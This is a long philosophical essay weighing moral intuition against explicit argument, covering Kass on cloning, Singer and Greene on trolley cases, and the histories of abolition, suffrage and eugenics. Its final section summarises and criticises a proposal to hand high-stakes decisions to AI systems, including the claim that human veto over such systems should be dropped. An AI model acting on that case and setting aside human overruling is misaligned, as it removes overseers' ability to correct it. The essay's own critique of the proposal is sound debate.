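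People have given up many repugnances they once felt. Sixteen American states still banned marriage between people of different races when the Supreme Court struck such laws down in 1967. Kass's own field has another example. In 1972 he warned that new ways of making babies would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. By 1998 he was listing in vitro fertilisation (fertilising an egg outside the body) among the practices people had grown accustomed to, and millions of families have used it since.

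Kass replies, following Dostoyevsky, that people get used to everything, so a repugnance may fade only because they have become coarser. He is right that fading alone proves little, especially if, as he says of cloning, it comes from films, cartoons and jokes. But it matters how the feeling fades. With in vitro fertilisation, people met the children. If the repugnance had been a warning about what would happen to the children, meeting them should have confirmed it, but it did the opposite. Kass could answer that the damage was to the meaning of procreation, which no number of happy children would reveal. But then it's hard to see how anyone could have learned of the damage from experience.

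We can't estimate from past cases how often repugnance is wrong, because the examples that come to mind are the ones people later abandoned. People don't think to count a revulsion they still share, such as the one at cannibalism, as a success. The abandoned examples show only that disgust can be strong, widespread and inexplicable, yet completely wrong.

### Singer's case against relying on intuitions

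The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks that even the intuitions people have kept deserve much less respect than they get. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) starts from evolution. People feel they owe more to their children than to strangers, and genes that produce such feelings spread more easily than genes that don't. People resent cheats, and monkeys that pick parasites off one another turn on those that never return the favour. These explanations show why people would have the feelings whether or not the feelings were right. They don't show that the feelings are mistaken, and Singer says that evolution can't justify a moral view either.

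Singer then turns to the trolley cases. For most of human history, he argues, people lived in small groups and could kill only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They evolved a powerful aversion to killing in these ways, but not to killing by flipping a switch. This is why people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge but feel comparatively little about diverting the trolley. Singer concludes that how long each method of killing has been available has no moral importance.

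If Singer is right, Thomson and others failed to find the principle behind their verdicts because there isn't one. The surgeon case looked like evidence that a verdict can be justified even when nobody can say why, but on Singer's approach, the verdict may have a cause and no justification.

Singer's larger target is the method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. They use moral judgments somewhat as a scientist uses observations. Singer objects that a scientific theory is supposed to explain its data, while a moral theory is supposed to guide what people do, and a good one might require them to give up every intuition they started with. Defenders can widen the method to allow this, but he thinks it then has almost no content.

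But his explanation of the trolley judgments is incomplete. When the agent always threw a switch, Hauser and colleagues still found that people judged harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect, though the gap was smaller. Physical closeness can't explain that remaining gap. Something else is affecting people's judgments, and it might be a morally relevant distinction or another quirk of the mind.

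### Greene's argument, step by step

Joshua Greene, the psychologist and philosopher whose experiments Singer relies on, turned this kind of doubt into a more precise argument in 2014. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and usually good enough, and a manual mode, which is slow but can cope with anything. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

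1. Some moral judgments come from an automatic, emotional system and others from slower conscious reasoning.
2. On unfamiliar problems, people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic reactions.
3. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
4. Automatic reactions produce typically deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning produces typically consequentialist ones.
5. So on unfamiliar moral problems, people should trust consequentialist judgments more than deontological ones.

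The case for trusting reasoning on unfamiliar problems is that automatic reactions have to be trained by trial and error, whether in a person's ancestors, their culture or their own life. Without that training, Greene thinks a reliable reaction would be a "cognitive miracle". In the lecture slides *Cognitive Miracles*, Butterfill points out that fast judgments sometimes do work in unfamiliar conditions. People can interpret cartoons, or a display of moving points of light, although nothing like them existed while human vision was evolving. So fast judgments may be right about some particular kind of unfamiliar case, and it would be a miracle only if they were right about unfamiliar cases in general. That is enough for Greene's purposes as long as nobody can say which unfamiliar cases they get right.

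Greene's argument also depends on reasoning doing better than intuition, and this part is weaker. He accepts that reasoning offers more opportunities for error, since each step can go wrong. On a new problem, a person's beliefs about what will happen may be as poor as their feelings. People can inspect and correct reasoning, so it probably does better over time, but not necessarily on the first attempt.

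Dale attacks the claim that many moral problems are unfamiliar. Greene says people absorb the fear of guns from their culture, yet he treats driving as unfamiliar to a learner. Guns and cars are both recent inventions, and most learners have been riding in cars since birth. Dale argues that every decision is partly old and partly new, and concludes that philosophers should stop distinguishing familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. This is probably too strong, because a distinction can have clear cases even when its boundary is vague. Cloning a child, for example, is plainly less familiar than lying to a friend.

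The footbridge case, Greene's favourite example, is harder to classify. In Singer's account, pushing someone is an ancient act and throwing a switch is a new one. Someone who distrusts reactions to new things might then distrust the calm people feel about the switch and conclude, as Thomson eventually did, that the bystander must not turn the trolley either. Greene replies that the outcome makes the footbridge case unfamiliar, because people learned to recoil from violence in a world where it almost always ends badly, and in this case, by stipulation, it ends well.

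Greene illustrates this with an experiment on rats. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take it out, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because it has attached a good feeling to the act itself and the feeling persists after the act stops being useful. Psychologists call this model-free learning. In model-based learning, an animal represents what its actions lead to and can change course when the results no longer matter to it. Greene imagines a philosophical rat that explains its lever-pressing as a duty.

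The comparison works only if the feeling against pushing a man to his death is, like the rat's, a stand-in for expected results. A deontologist will deny this and can say that people who recoil from violence have learned that nobody may use victims in this way, even when doing so would produce better results overall. Neither Greene's evidence about how the feeling arises nor the comparison with the rat settles which view is right.

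The link between automatic reactions and deontology is the weakest part of the argument. Greene's brain scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people made deontological judgments, and more in regions associated with reasoning when they made consequentialist ones. Singer also relied on a finding that people who approved of pushing took longer to answer, as though they had to overcome a feeling. But in 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed those response times and traced the pattern to a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the violence. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane 2012) argues that the whole link rests on a misreading of the evidence. There are also obvious exceptions, such as someone who works through the four conditions of double effect and concludes, by slow and conscious reasoning, that the man must not be pushed.

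Without that link, the argument still gives people a reason to be wary of quick verdicts on new problems, but not a reason to be consequentialists. It also doesn't challenge intuitions about most of daily life. Greene thinks moral intuitions are fairly good at getting people to cooperate within a group, and Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, argues that even a utilitarian should rely on them for personal conduct. Tact and loyalty to friends are mostly matters of personal conduct.

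Greene is more critical of intuitions about public controversies such as abortion or capital punishment, even old ones, because people learn what their own group rewards, and decades of experience can make them more partisan. He adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. That is true if the sides are equal in number, but if nine people in ten hold one view, it's possible that only one in ten is wrong. The same reasoning applies to explicit arguments, since at least one must have failed when two reach opposite conclusions.

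### Do principles rest on intuitions too?

A common reply to Singer and Greene is that their own principles are intuitions. "Five deaths are worse than one" has no proof, and anyone who rejects all intuitions has to give it up along with the verdict about the footbridge.

Singer answers that this intuition is of a different kind. Evolution gave people no general love of humanity, he argues, so it can't explain why the deaths of five strangers seem worse than the death of one. He calls this a rational intuition and compares it to an axiom of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. Greene distinguishes the two intuitions differently. He agrees that every moral judgment depends on some bare claim of value, but says the utilitarian's claim is about a goal, such as happiness, and people can then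 work out which actions serve it. The intuition against pushing is attached directly to a type of action, so it can't change when the action has unusual results.

Both answers identify a real difference, but neither shows that the favoured intuitions are true. A belief that evolution didn't produce may still be wrong for another reason. If intuitions need training, the one behind Sidgwick's axiom lacks it, because nobody has ever received feedback on the axiom. Testing the axiom against particular cases would be reflective equilibrium, which Singer rejects. He admits that it isn't easy to say what a rational basis for a moral judgment would be, and offers his view as the only alternative to moral scepticism.

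Singer's own best-known argument is a further difficulty. Harman (2015), in *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics*, observes that Singer's case for giving much more to famine relief relies on a verdict about a man who walks past a drowning child. The man ought to save the child even though he will muddy his suit, and this supports the general principle that people should prevent bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything comparably important. Dale also uses the rescue of a drowning child to explain what Greene means by an automatic emotional reaction. If people should set such reactions aside, one of the most effective arguments in modern ethics loses much of its force, though Singer could reply that the child only illustrates the principle.

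### Evidence of a reason, or a commitment

*When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, an essay on an online forum, distinguishes two things people may be doing when they appeal to an intuition. A chess grandmaster who feels that White is better placed is making a prediction, so it makes sense to ask how often such predictions come true. Someone who finds it obvious that a statement and its denial can't both be true is not predicting anything, so it would be odd to object that she has no experience of worlds with a different logic.

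"It just seems wrong to push him" could mean either of two things. The feeling may be a sign of some morally important difference between the footbridge and the switch that nobody has yet described. Or the speaker may hold, as a basic commitment, that one must not push people to their deaths, and not think this needs a further reason. The essay argues that Greene and Singer have plausibly undermined the claim about an undiscovered difference. Their doubts about reliability don't apply to the commitment, though the essay criticises it too, because nothing deeper supports it. Treating the intuition as a basic commitment is also a less useful way to avoid those doubts for people who believe in moral facts, since for them even a basic commitment is an attempt to get those facts right.

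The claim that intuitions carry moral knowledge assumes that they are evidence about what is right or wrong. If they are only commitments, a drift toward views that are easy to put into words might still take away something people care about, but they would not be losing knowledge.

If an intuition is treated as evidence, a long, unsuccessful search for the reason behind it should count against it, but how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 80% confident that a good reason lies behind the verdict on the footbridge, and thinks philosophers would have had an even chance of finding such a reason by now. Their failure should lower her confidence to 67%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) is two thirds. If she agrees with McDowell that such reasons are usually hard to state, she might give philosophers only a 10% chance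 of success, and her confidence should fall only to 78%.

### When an unexplained intuition deserves weight

Railton and Greene agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Greene says they have no fundamental disagreement about the strengths and limits of learned intuition. He compares their exchange to one between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts. Kahneman and Klein set out to argue but found they agreed that an intuition is worth trusting if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had the chance to learn it. Butterfill, in *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, quotes a similar rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which is to trust intuition when past experience is representative and well supported by feedback, and to be careful otherwise.

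This suggests three conditions for moral intuitions. The person should have met many similar cases. They should have had some way to find out when they were wrong, such as the hurt or resentment of the people affected, or their own later regret. And the intuition should not obviously serve their own interests or those of their group. The last condition is necessary because power can cut off feedback. A manager who has dismissed a hundred people without feeling guilty has plenty of experience, but the people who could tell him he did it badly no longer work for him.

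Suppose a man tells a friend that his marriage is in trouble. He doesn't ask her to keep it to herself. A week later someone they both know asks how he is, and she feels that she shouldn't say, although this person is sympathetic and might be able to help. She can't explain why. People have confided in her since she was at school, and she has seen how they react when others discuss what they said. It has happened to her too. She gains nothing by keeping quiet and would probably enjoy the conversation. Her intuition meets all three conditions reasonably well, and she'd be right to trust it over a neat argument that telling would do more good than harm. But if the man had talked of killing himself, she would probably have little experience of such a situation, and she should think it through.

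The repugnance at human cloning does much worse. Nobody who felt it in 1997 had met a cloned person or had any feedback on whether the feeling was right. Most people had no obvious stake, though they gave up little by forbidding something that only a few infertile couples might want. Their disgust deserves little weight as a verdict on cloning as a whole.

Parts of the repugnance may deserve more weight. Kass worries about a child who grows up as the copy of someone whose life is already known, with parents who chose a star athlete's genes and are waiting for the athlete to appear. People have no experience of clones, but they have plenty of experience of parents who decide in advance who their child will be, and have seen how the children feel about it. Kass managed to put into words this part of the repugnance, which draws on that experience. His most straightforward objection doesn't depend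 on repugnance. Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, and trying this with people would mean experimenting on children who could not consent.

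## The case that explicit argument drove moral progress

Kass's most straightforward objection to cloning people was also the one that anybody could state and check. Philosophers who credit explicit argument with moral progress would expect this, because they think prejudices do badly and sound opinions do well when people have to defend them aloud to others who don't share them. If they are right, most of the shift that others fear, toward moral views that people can defend in argument, would be progress.

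### Singer's escalator

The best-known version of this view is in Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), published more than twenty years before his paper attacking intuitions about trolleys. The book compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator that leads up and out of sight. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes reportedly opened Euclid at a theorem, swore it was impossible, and worked back through the proofs until he had to accept it. Similarly, the people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know that this would lead to square roots.

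The first step in ethics is having to justify oneself to a group. Suppose a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, but objects when anyone takes her own. The others ask what the difference is, and "it benefits me" won't satisfy them. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior. She may be saying this purely out of self-interest, but it commits her to giving the same share to anyone who fights as well, and to taking less herself when her skills decline.

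Once someone accepts that her own interests count no more than her neighbours', she can ask why her society's interests should count more than another society's. If her only answer is that the society is hers, she is relying on a kind of reason she has already rejected. Peter Singer thinks this line of thought leads from the family to the tribe, the nation, all of humanity and finally every animal that can feel pleasure or pain. Plato extended his concern only as far as other Greeks. He argued that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks and razing their houses, but he did not object to their treating non-Greeks this way.

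Singer also draws on the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American racism around the time of the Second World War. Myrdal thought public discussion put pressure on racist attitudes, because people who defended them also professed principles about all human beings, and somebody would eventually point out the inconsistency. He expected the pressure to grow as people travelled and talked more. In a preface written in 2010, Singer wondered how nearly free communication would affect the speed of moral progress, and remarked that the experiment was under way.

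Consistency may not take people all the way to equal concern for everyone. A French patriot and a German one can both accept the rule "Everyone should put their own country first" without contradiction, because it favours no country in particular. Singer would ask what supports the rule. If its good effects support it, the basic principle is still equal concern for everyone. If it is only somebody's preference, it should count as one preference among many. He found the third possibility, that the rule is true whatever anyone prefers, too mysterious to believe. But in the 2010 preface he wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics, which weakens this last reply. People who think some loyalties are simply right can therefore consistently stop short of equal concern.

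In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker used the escalator to help explain why violence has declined over the centuries, with stronger states, trade and wider reading among the other causes. His boldest suggestion is a "moral Flynn effect", named after the researcher who documented that IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. The gains were largest on questions that call for abstract thinking, and Pinker suspects that thinking abstractly also helps people see a situation from someone else's side. This is a guess based on two trends that coincided. Incomes rose and schooling and television spread in the same decades, so these changes might explain the decline in violence instead. Education also did not stop the Nazis from taking power in 1933 in Germany, then one of the best-educated countries in the world.

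### Huemer's convergence

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the history of moral change is evidence that people are gradually discovering moral truths. He points out that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery.

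He is impressed that the changes fit together. They all involve treating people as equals, respecting their dignity and using less violence against them, and they have gone the same way for centuries in nearly every part of the world. Genes can't explain this, since racist laws fell in the United States in the 1960s without any change in the gene pool. If slavery ended because industry made it unprofitable, votes for women and the end of judicial torture would still need other explanations, and it would be a coincidence that all these causes pushed in the same direction.

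Huemer proposes that moral progress can come from people who are only slightly less biased than their neighbours. At any time, a few such people notice some of their society's errors, though they usually miss others. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. In Huemer's account, these reformers tend to win, partly because they are more rational and so come across better in debate, and partly because many of them are authors, professors or political leaders. The next generation then builds on their reforms.

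Huemer is an unusual supporter of the view that argument drove moral progress, because he holds that moral knowledge ultimately rests on intuition. In his account, debate mostly spreads what a few people have already recognised. He also assumes that the people who come across better in debate are usually right, which is what people doubt if they think abundant AI-generated argument favours moral views that are easy to put into words.

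His treatment of adultery shows the difficulty. He writes that, on a purely intellectual level, it isn't obvious what great harm consensual adultery does, and he traces the traditional horror at it to evolution. This is a good reply to people who want to execute adulterers. But many people think a man wrongs his wife by deceiving her even if she never finds out, and they would struggle to say what harm he has done. Anyone who treats the inability to name a harm as a sign of bias will see progress in the loss of almost any view that is hard to put into words.

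Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values around the world seem to have moved in a liberal direction, but argues that this history fits better with the view that no moral truths exist independently of human minds. The trend alone can't settle the question, because values could move in one direction for centuries without moral truth being the cause.

### A conclusion that nobody wanted

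Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay against punishing sex between men. England hanged men for it until 1835. Bentham wrote that he had spent years looking for a good reason for such severity, but "upon the principle of utility I can find none".

Bentham argued that punishment causes suffering, so it needs to prevent some harm. When two men have sex, both are willing and both get pleasure from it. Nobody else has reason to be afraid, because nobody else has to take part. Some writers had claimed that the practice made men weak, but Bentham answered that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who were formidable soldiers. Others said that it would reduce the population, and he replied that by this reasoning monks deserved a worse punishment. He didn't think the remaining objection, that people found the practice disgusting, was a reason to hang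 anyone.

Almost everyone in England would have rejected Bentham's conclusion. He noticed that a writer who discussed the subject without showing rage would come under suspicion himself, and he never published the essay. The literary scholar Louis Crompton published it in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

For people who now agree with Bentham, his argument is one of the clearest historical examples of a compact argument being right when nearly everyone's intuitions were wrong. But hardly anyone read it, so it isn't evidence that such arguments persuade people. A similar argument did have readers in the 1950s. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between men, on the ground that private morality was not the law's business. The judge Patrick Devlin replied that a society could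 use the law against what ordinary people found intolerable and disgusting, much as Kass would later argue about cloning. Parliament took Wolfenden's advice ten years later, and the committee's argument probably helped to change the law. The much larger change in how people felt about gay men and women came later, and seems better explained by Railton's account, that people got to know some of them.

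Bentham's essay also has weaknesses. His word for the offence, "paederasty", covered the Greek custom of sex between men and adolescent boys. He set aside cases of force as a kind of rape, but paid little attention to whether a boy could consent. He also extended the argument to sex with animals, which few people have accepted. A reader persuaded by the main argument in 1785 could not easily have told which of its applications later generations would accept.

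### Mill on opinions rooted in feeling

John Stuart Mill began *The Subjection of Women* (1869) by explaining why he expected trouble. An opinion strongly rooted in people's feelings, he wrote, "gains rather than loses in stability" when the weight of argument is against it. A refutation might shake people who held the opinion because of an argument, but when they hold it because of a feeling, each defeat convinces them that the feeling must have some deeper ground that the arguments don't reach. They also keep producing new arguments to replace the ones they lost.

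Mill meant this as a description of prejudice, but it also fits anyone who remains certain that the surgeon must not cut up the young man after one explanation after another has failed. Such a person thinks the verdict has a deeper ground, and may well be right. So the fact that an opinion hardens under argument doesn't show whether it is a prejudice.

Mill had a further reason to distrust this particular feeling. Men thought they knew what women were naturally fit for, but they had only seen women who had been brought up to obey. In the terms Kahneman and Klein agreed on, men had plenty of experience, but it was unrepresentative, and the women who could have corrected them had good reasons to keep quiet.

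If Mill was right about feelings, argument changes opinion more slowly than both its admirers and its critics expect. His own campaign for women's suffrage is consistent with this. In 1867 he asked the House of Commons to replace "man" with "person" in a bill that extended the vote, and lost by 196 to 73. British women didn't get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. In the meantime they marched, went to prison and kept the factories running through a war, so argument deserves only some of the credit.

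### How Britain gave up slavery

The campaign against the British slave trade owed a good deal to a student essay. In 1785 Cambridge University set a Latin prize question on whether it was right to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, who was 25, entered for the honour of winning, and won. Riding to London afterwards, he couldn't stop thinking about the subject. He got off his horse and concluded that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end what it described.

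Clarkson is one of the best examples of Singer's escalator, but more than logic moved him. He had read accounts of the trade to write the essay, and those were what kept him awake at night.

In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and eleven others formed a committee in London, and he spent much of the next few years collecting testimony. He questioned sailors in the slaving ports and bought shackles and thumbscrews to show people. The committee printed a plan of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with 482 people packed into it. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published the story of his life in 1789 and toured the country selling it. This evidence rebutted particular claims. A Liverpool trader, for example, had told an official inquiry that crews perfumed the captives' quarters with frankincense and lime juice. Reasoning about human equality could not have shown that he was misleading the inquiry.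 The testimony supplied premises that the argument needed, and it also moved people who never considered the argument.

Campaigners organised public opinion to put pressure on Parliament. In 1792 they sent it 519 petitions with about 390,000 names, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar in protest. The Commons voted that year to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords put the matter off. War with France then made popular campaigns look dangerous. Abolitionists broke the deadlock in 1806 with a bill, drafted by the lawyer James Stephen, to stop British traders supplying slaves to enemy colonies. Its supporters presented it as a war measure and kept quiet about the moral case. It ended a large part of the trade, and Parliament abolished the rest in 1807.

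Slavery itself continued in the colonies, and most leading abolitionists wanted to end it gradually. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, a former schoolteacher from Leicester, published a pamphlet titled *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that if slavery was wrong, it was wrong now. Women's anti-slavery societies took up her position, and in 1830 the national society did too. Her argument was shorter than the gradualists' and also better, and it seems to have persuaded the movement, though not yet Parliament.

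Enslaved people had been making the system harder to defend and more expensive to keep. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue they rebelled in 1791, fought off French, Spanish and British armies, and founded Haiti in 1804. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica. The authorities killed several hundred of them, and the reprisals shocked the British public. Parliament passed an abolition act in 1833. It paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

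Historians can't rerun the century without one of these causes. But arguments against slavery had been in print for generations before 1787 without much effect on British law, so argument alone was clearly not enough. It does seem to have influenced who joined the campaign and what they asked for. Without a case that slavery was wrong, Clarkson would have had no reason to go to the ports, and Heyrick's readers would have gone on asking for less.

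### Anderson on what the armchair leaves out

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), that the campaigners and the enslaved people not only applied pressure but also produced moral knowledge that nobody could have reached by thinking. For her, morality consists of rules that everyone could accept, and philosophers are a small, unrepresentative group who are badly placed to know what other people can accept.

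Anderson's example of a failure of armchair reasoning is Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher. He agreed that slavery violated people's rights, but he worried that sudden emancipation would ruin the economy and the owners. He therefore proposed a process so slow that most people then being born into slavery would stay in it for decades. Yet he demanded equal rights for women at once. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. A believer in argument could answer that Condorcet's mistake was an inconsistency, which argument is good at exposing, and Heyrick did expose it in a pamphlet.

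Anderson's best evidence concerns the American South. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than northern wage workers, because their owners would not throw them out when the price of cotton fell. But a steady stream of people escaped from slavery to the north, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. As she says, this makes the claim preposterous.

The case from the escapes is itself a compact and very good argument. But its main premise came from people who risked their lives to escape. Once they had, an AI system could have written ten thousand versions of the argument, but nobody could have written it before. Anderson has shown that good arguments often depend on what people do and on whether others listen to those who are harmed, not that arguments don't matter.

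The same problem continued after emancipation. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) looks at how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States worked out what free labour meant in practice. Freed people contested the terms they were offered, and in all three places they ended up with more freedom than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, even though those abolitionists had the right principle.

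Her account works less well for those who can't protest, such as animals, infants and people who haven't been born. Laws against animal cruelty exist because people argued on animals' behalf, and her history of slavery does least to explain this part of Singer's expanding circle.

Some abolitionists thought that debate could do harm. Yaure (2018), in *Deliberation and Emancipation*, finds in the writings of the Black abolitionists Frederick Douglass and Martin Delany reasons to think that taking part in reasonable political discussion can set back the cause of emancipation. In his Fourth of July speech in 1852, Douglass asked whether he had to prove that a slave was a man, since arguing the point would treat it as open. He then observed that Virginia would put a Black man to death for seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two of them, and nobody writes criminal laws for creatures that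 can't be responsible for what they do. He said the country needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument". Although he had just given a convincing argument himself, his worry was sound, because a fluent case on each side of a question can make it look more open than it is.

### Honour and security

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah looked for the arguments that ended duelling in Britain, foot-binding in China and slavery in the British Empire, and reported that all of them had long been familiar. He found no sign that "people were bowled over by new moral arguments" (quoted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book). According to The Independent's article on the book, the church had long condemned duelling, Enlightenment philosophers thought it irrational and governments had banned it. Yet the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister, which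 would have been unthinkable less than three decades later.

Appiah's explanation is that ideas of honour changed. Hamilton College's *Appiah Addresses Changing Codes of Honor in Levitt Lecture* summarises the other two cases. Educated Chinese people began to see foot-binding as foreigners saw it and felt it disgraced the nation. British workers turned against slavery because it made labour look like something for inferiors.

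Appiah's finding, which the New York Review of Books describes as a long period in which moral arguments "led to no change in actual behavior", is strong evidence against the idea that a good argument wins as soon as someone thinks of it. It is weaker evidence about whether arguments change opinions. A man may think duelling is wrong and still fight because refusing would disgrace him. Chinese parents who thought foot-binding cruel went on binding their daughters' feet because otherwise no family would accept the girls as brides. Reformers helped these already convinced parents by founding societies whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to let their sons marry women with unbound feet.

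Appiah's finding still gives reason to doubt that abundant AI-generated argument will have large effects, good or bad. If people knew the case against duelling for centuries and kept duelling, thousands more statements of it would probably not have stopped them.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell trace moral progress to how safe people feel. They propose that humans evolved to limit their concern to their own group when they see signs of danger, such as disease, violence or hostile strangers, and that they can include outsiders when life is secure. Buchanan and Powell think reasoning matters too, because people can criticise the rules they live by. But they expect reasoning to widen a society's concern only in favourable conditions, and a leader who makes people feel threatened can narrow that concern again without any new argument.

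Huemer considers a theory of this type and rejects it. He says that aristocrats in the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. He also argues that humans lived in poor societies for nearly all of their history, so evolution had no chance to prepare them for prosperity. But the theory needn't be about prosperity. Early groups met both dangerous strangers and strangers worth trading with, so a flexible response could have been useful. And an aristocrat who had to fight his rivals and keep down his peasants may not have felt safe. This answers Huemer, but the theory becomes hard to test if it can count even aristocrats as insecure.

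### Arguments for the wrong side

Campaigners for bad causes have also used arguments. In an article for The Root's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, Appiah warns that people living through a moral campaign may struggle to tell whether it will look more like abolition or Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

Defenders of American slavery produced a large literature, which an outline by the reference publisher EBSCO describes as a mixture of biblical literalism and conservative social theory. The social theory held that a society of fixed ranks was best, and John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, used it to argue that slavery was "a positive good". The biblical argument needed much less explanation. Leviticus told the Israelites that they could buy slaves from the surrounding nations and leave them to their sons. Abolitionists had to answer that the general spirit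 of scripture outweighed such passages. In *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006), the historian Mark Noll argued that the simplicity of the proslavery reading gave it much of its power among Protestants who trusted the plain words of the text.

The proslavery argument was compact, at least in its religious form. Its persuasiveness is harder to judge. Most of the southerners who accepted it lived in a society that depended on slavery, and it never won over the north as a whole. It also faced little competition in the south, where mobs burned abolitionist mail and states banned abolitionist writing. Its main effect may have been to reassure people who already had reasons to want it to be true, which fits Mill's remark about fresh arguments replacing the lost ones.

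Eugenics is a harder case for the view that argument drives moral progress, because it appealed to many people with nothing obvious to gain. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Eugenicists argued that farmers improve cattle by choosing which ones breed, and that people also pass on their strengths and weaknesses, so a society that wants healthier and more capable people should encourage some of its members to have children and prevent others. Biologists, economists, feminists and socialists all accepted versions of this argument, and about thirty American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people without their consent.

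In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one, in an opinion by Oliver Wendell Holmes that ran only a few pages. Holmes reasoned that a state that could send its best citizens to die in a war could ask a smaller sacrifice of others, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," he wrote. Carrie Buck, the woman in the case, had become pregnant after a rape, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's.

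The argument was bad even on its own terms, but seeing why took some mathematics. Suppose that people have a condition only if they inherit a particular version of a gene from both parents, and that 1 person in 10,000 has the condition. That version then makes up 1% of the copies of the gene in the population, and almost all copies of it are in healthy carriers, who outnumber the people with the condition by about 200 to 1. If nobody with the condition ever has children, the version's share after *n* generations is 0.01 ÷ (1 + 0.01*n*). Halving it takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, ten years before Holmes wrote his opinion, but they made much less of an impression than the comparison with cattle.

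Much of the organised opposition to sterilisation came from Catholics. Their doctrine was explicit, but it rested on a long tradition about the purposes of marriage and the body, which most educated Protestants found unconvincing. Other opponents felt that nobody should treat people as livestock. Both groups were right, but in 1927 both would probably have lost a debate with Holmes.

Singer could say that eugenicists failed to reason far enough, since they gave the interests of people like Buck almost no weight. That is true and easy to put into words, and critics said it at the time, but it took the crimes of Nazi Germany to discredit the movement. Some American states kept sterilising people into the 1970s. Eugenics also fits Huemer's account of how reformers win. The eugenicists were authors, professors and political leaders who thought themselves free of the prejudices of their day and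 made a good impression.

### AIs that act on moral arguments

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) puts more faith in moral argument than Singer did. The essay proposes that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should consider moral arguments explicitly and sometimes change their priorities because of them. Nearly every past society did terrible things without noticing, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. The essay suggests that we may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals, and may later ignore that of conscious computer programs.

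Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if people stayed in charge and AI only advised them, they would ignore the advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely act on that conclusion. On this view, letting humans overrule a wise AI would be like letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

This is a striking concession from someone who believes in moral argument. If people mostly ignore arguments for unwelcome conclusions, then producing many more of them won't shift public opinion very far, and will bring about little of either the change Singer hopes for or the drift. But the proposal would also make public opinion matter less. If compact arguments sway AI systems too easily, the drift could happen in those systems' values, and it would affect everyone even if no people had been persuaded.

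People would also find it hard to notice. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral view to look "bizarre and alien" to us, so widespread horror at an AI's decision would not be much of a warning. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics doesn't seem verifiable the way a chess win is, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. That test would reward the same skill in explicit argument that Holmes had.

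The essay includes safeguards. The AI systems should first show that they have no hidden aims and do well on smaller decisions, and they should stay willing to change their minds. Governments might require systems from several companies to agree before acting. If the handover came early, people should have a legal way to take power back. This legal route seems the most useful safeguard, since systems trained on similar text might agree because they share a bias. It would also restore, at least for a while, the human veto that the essay argues against.

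### Counting the arguments that lost

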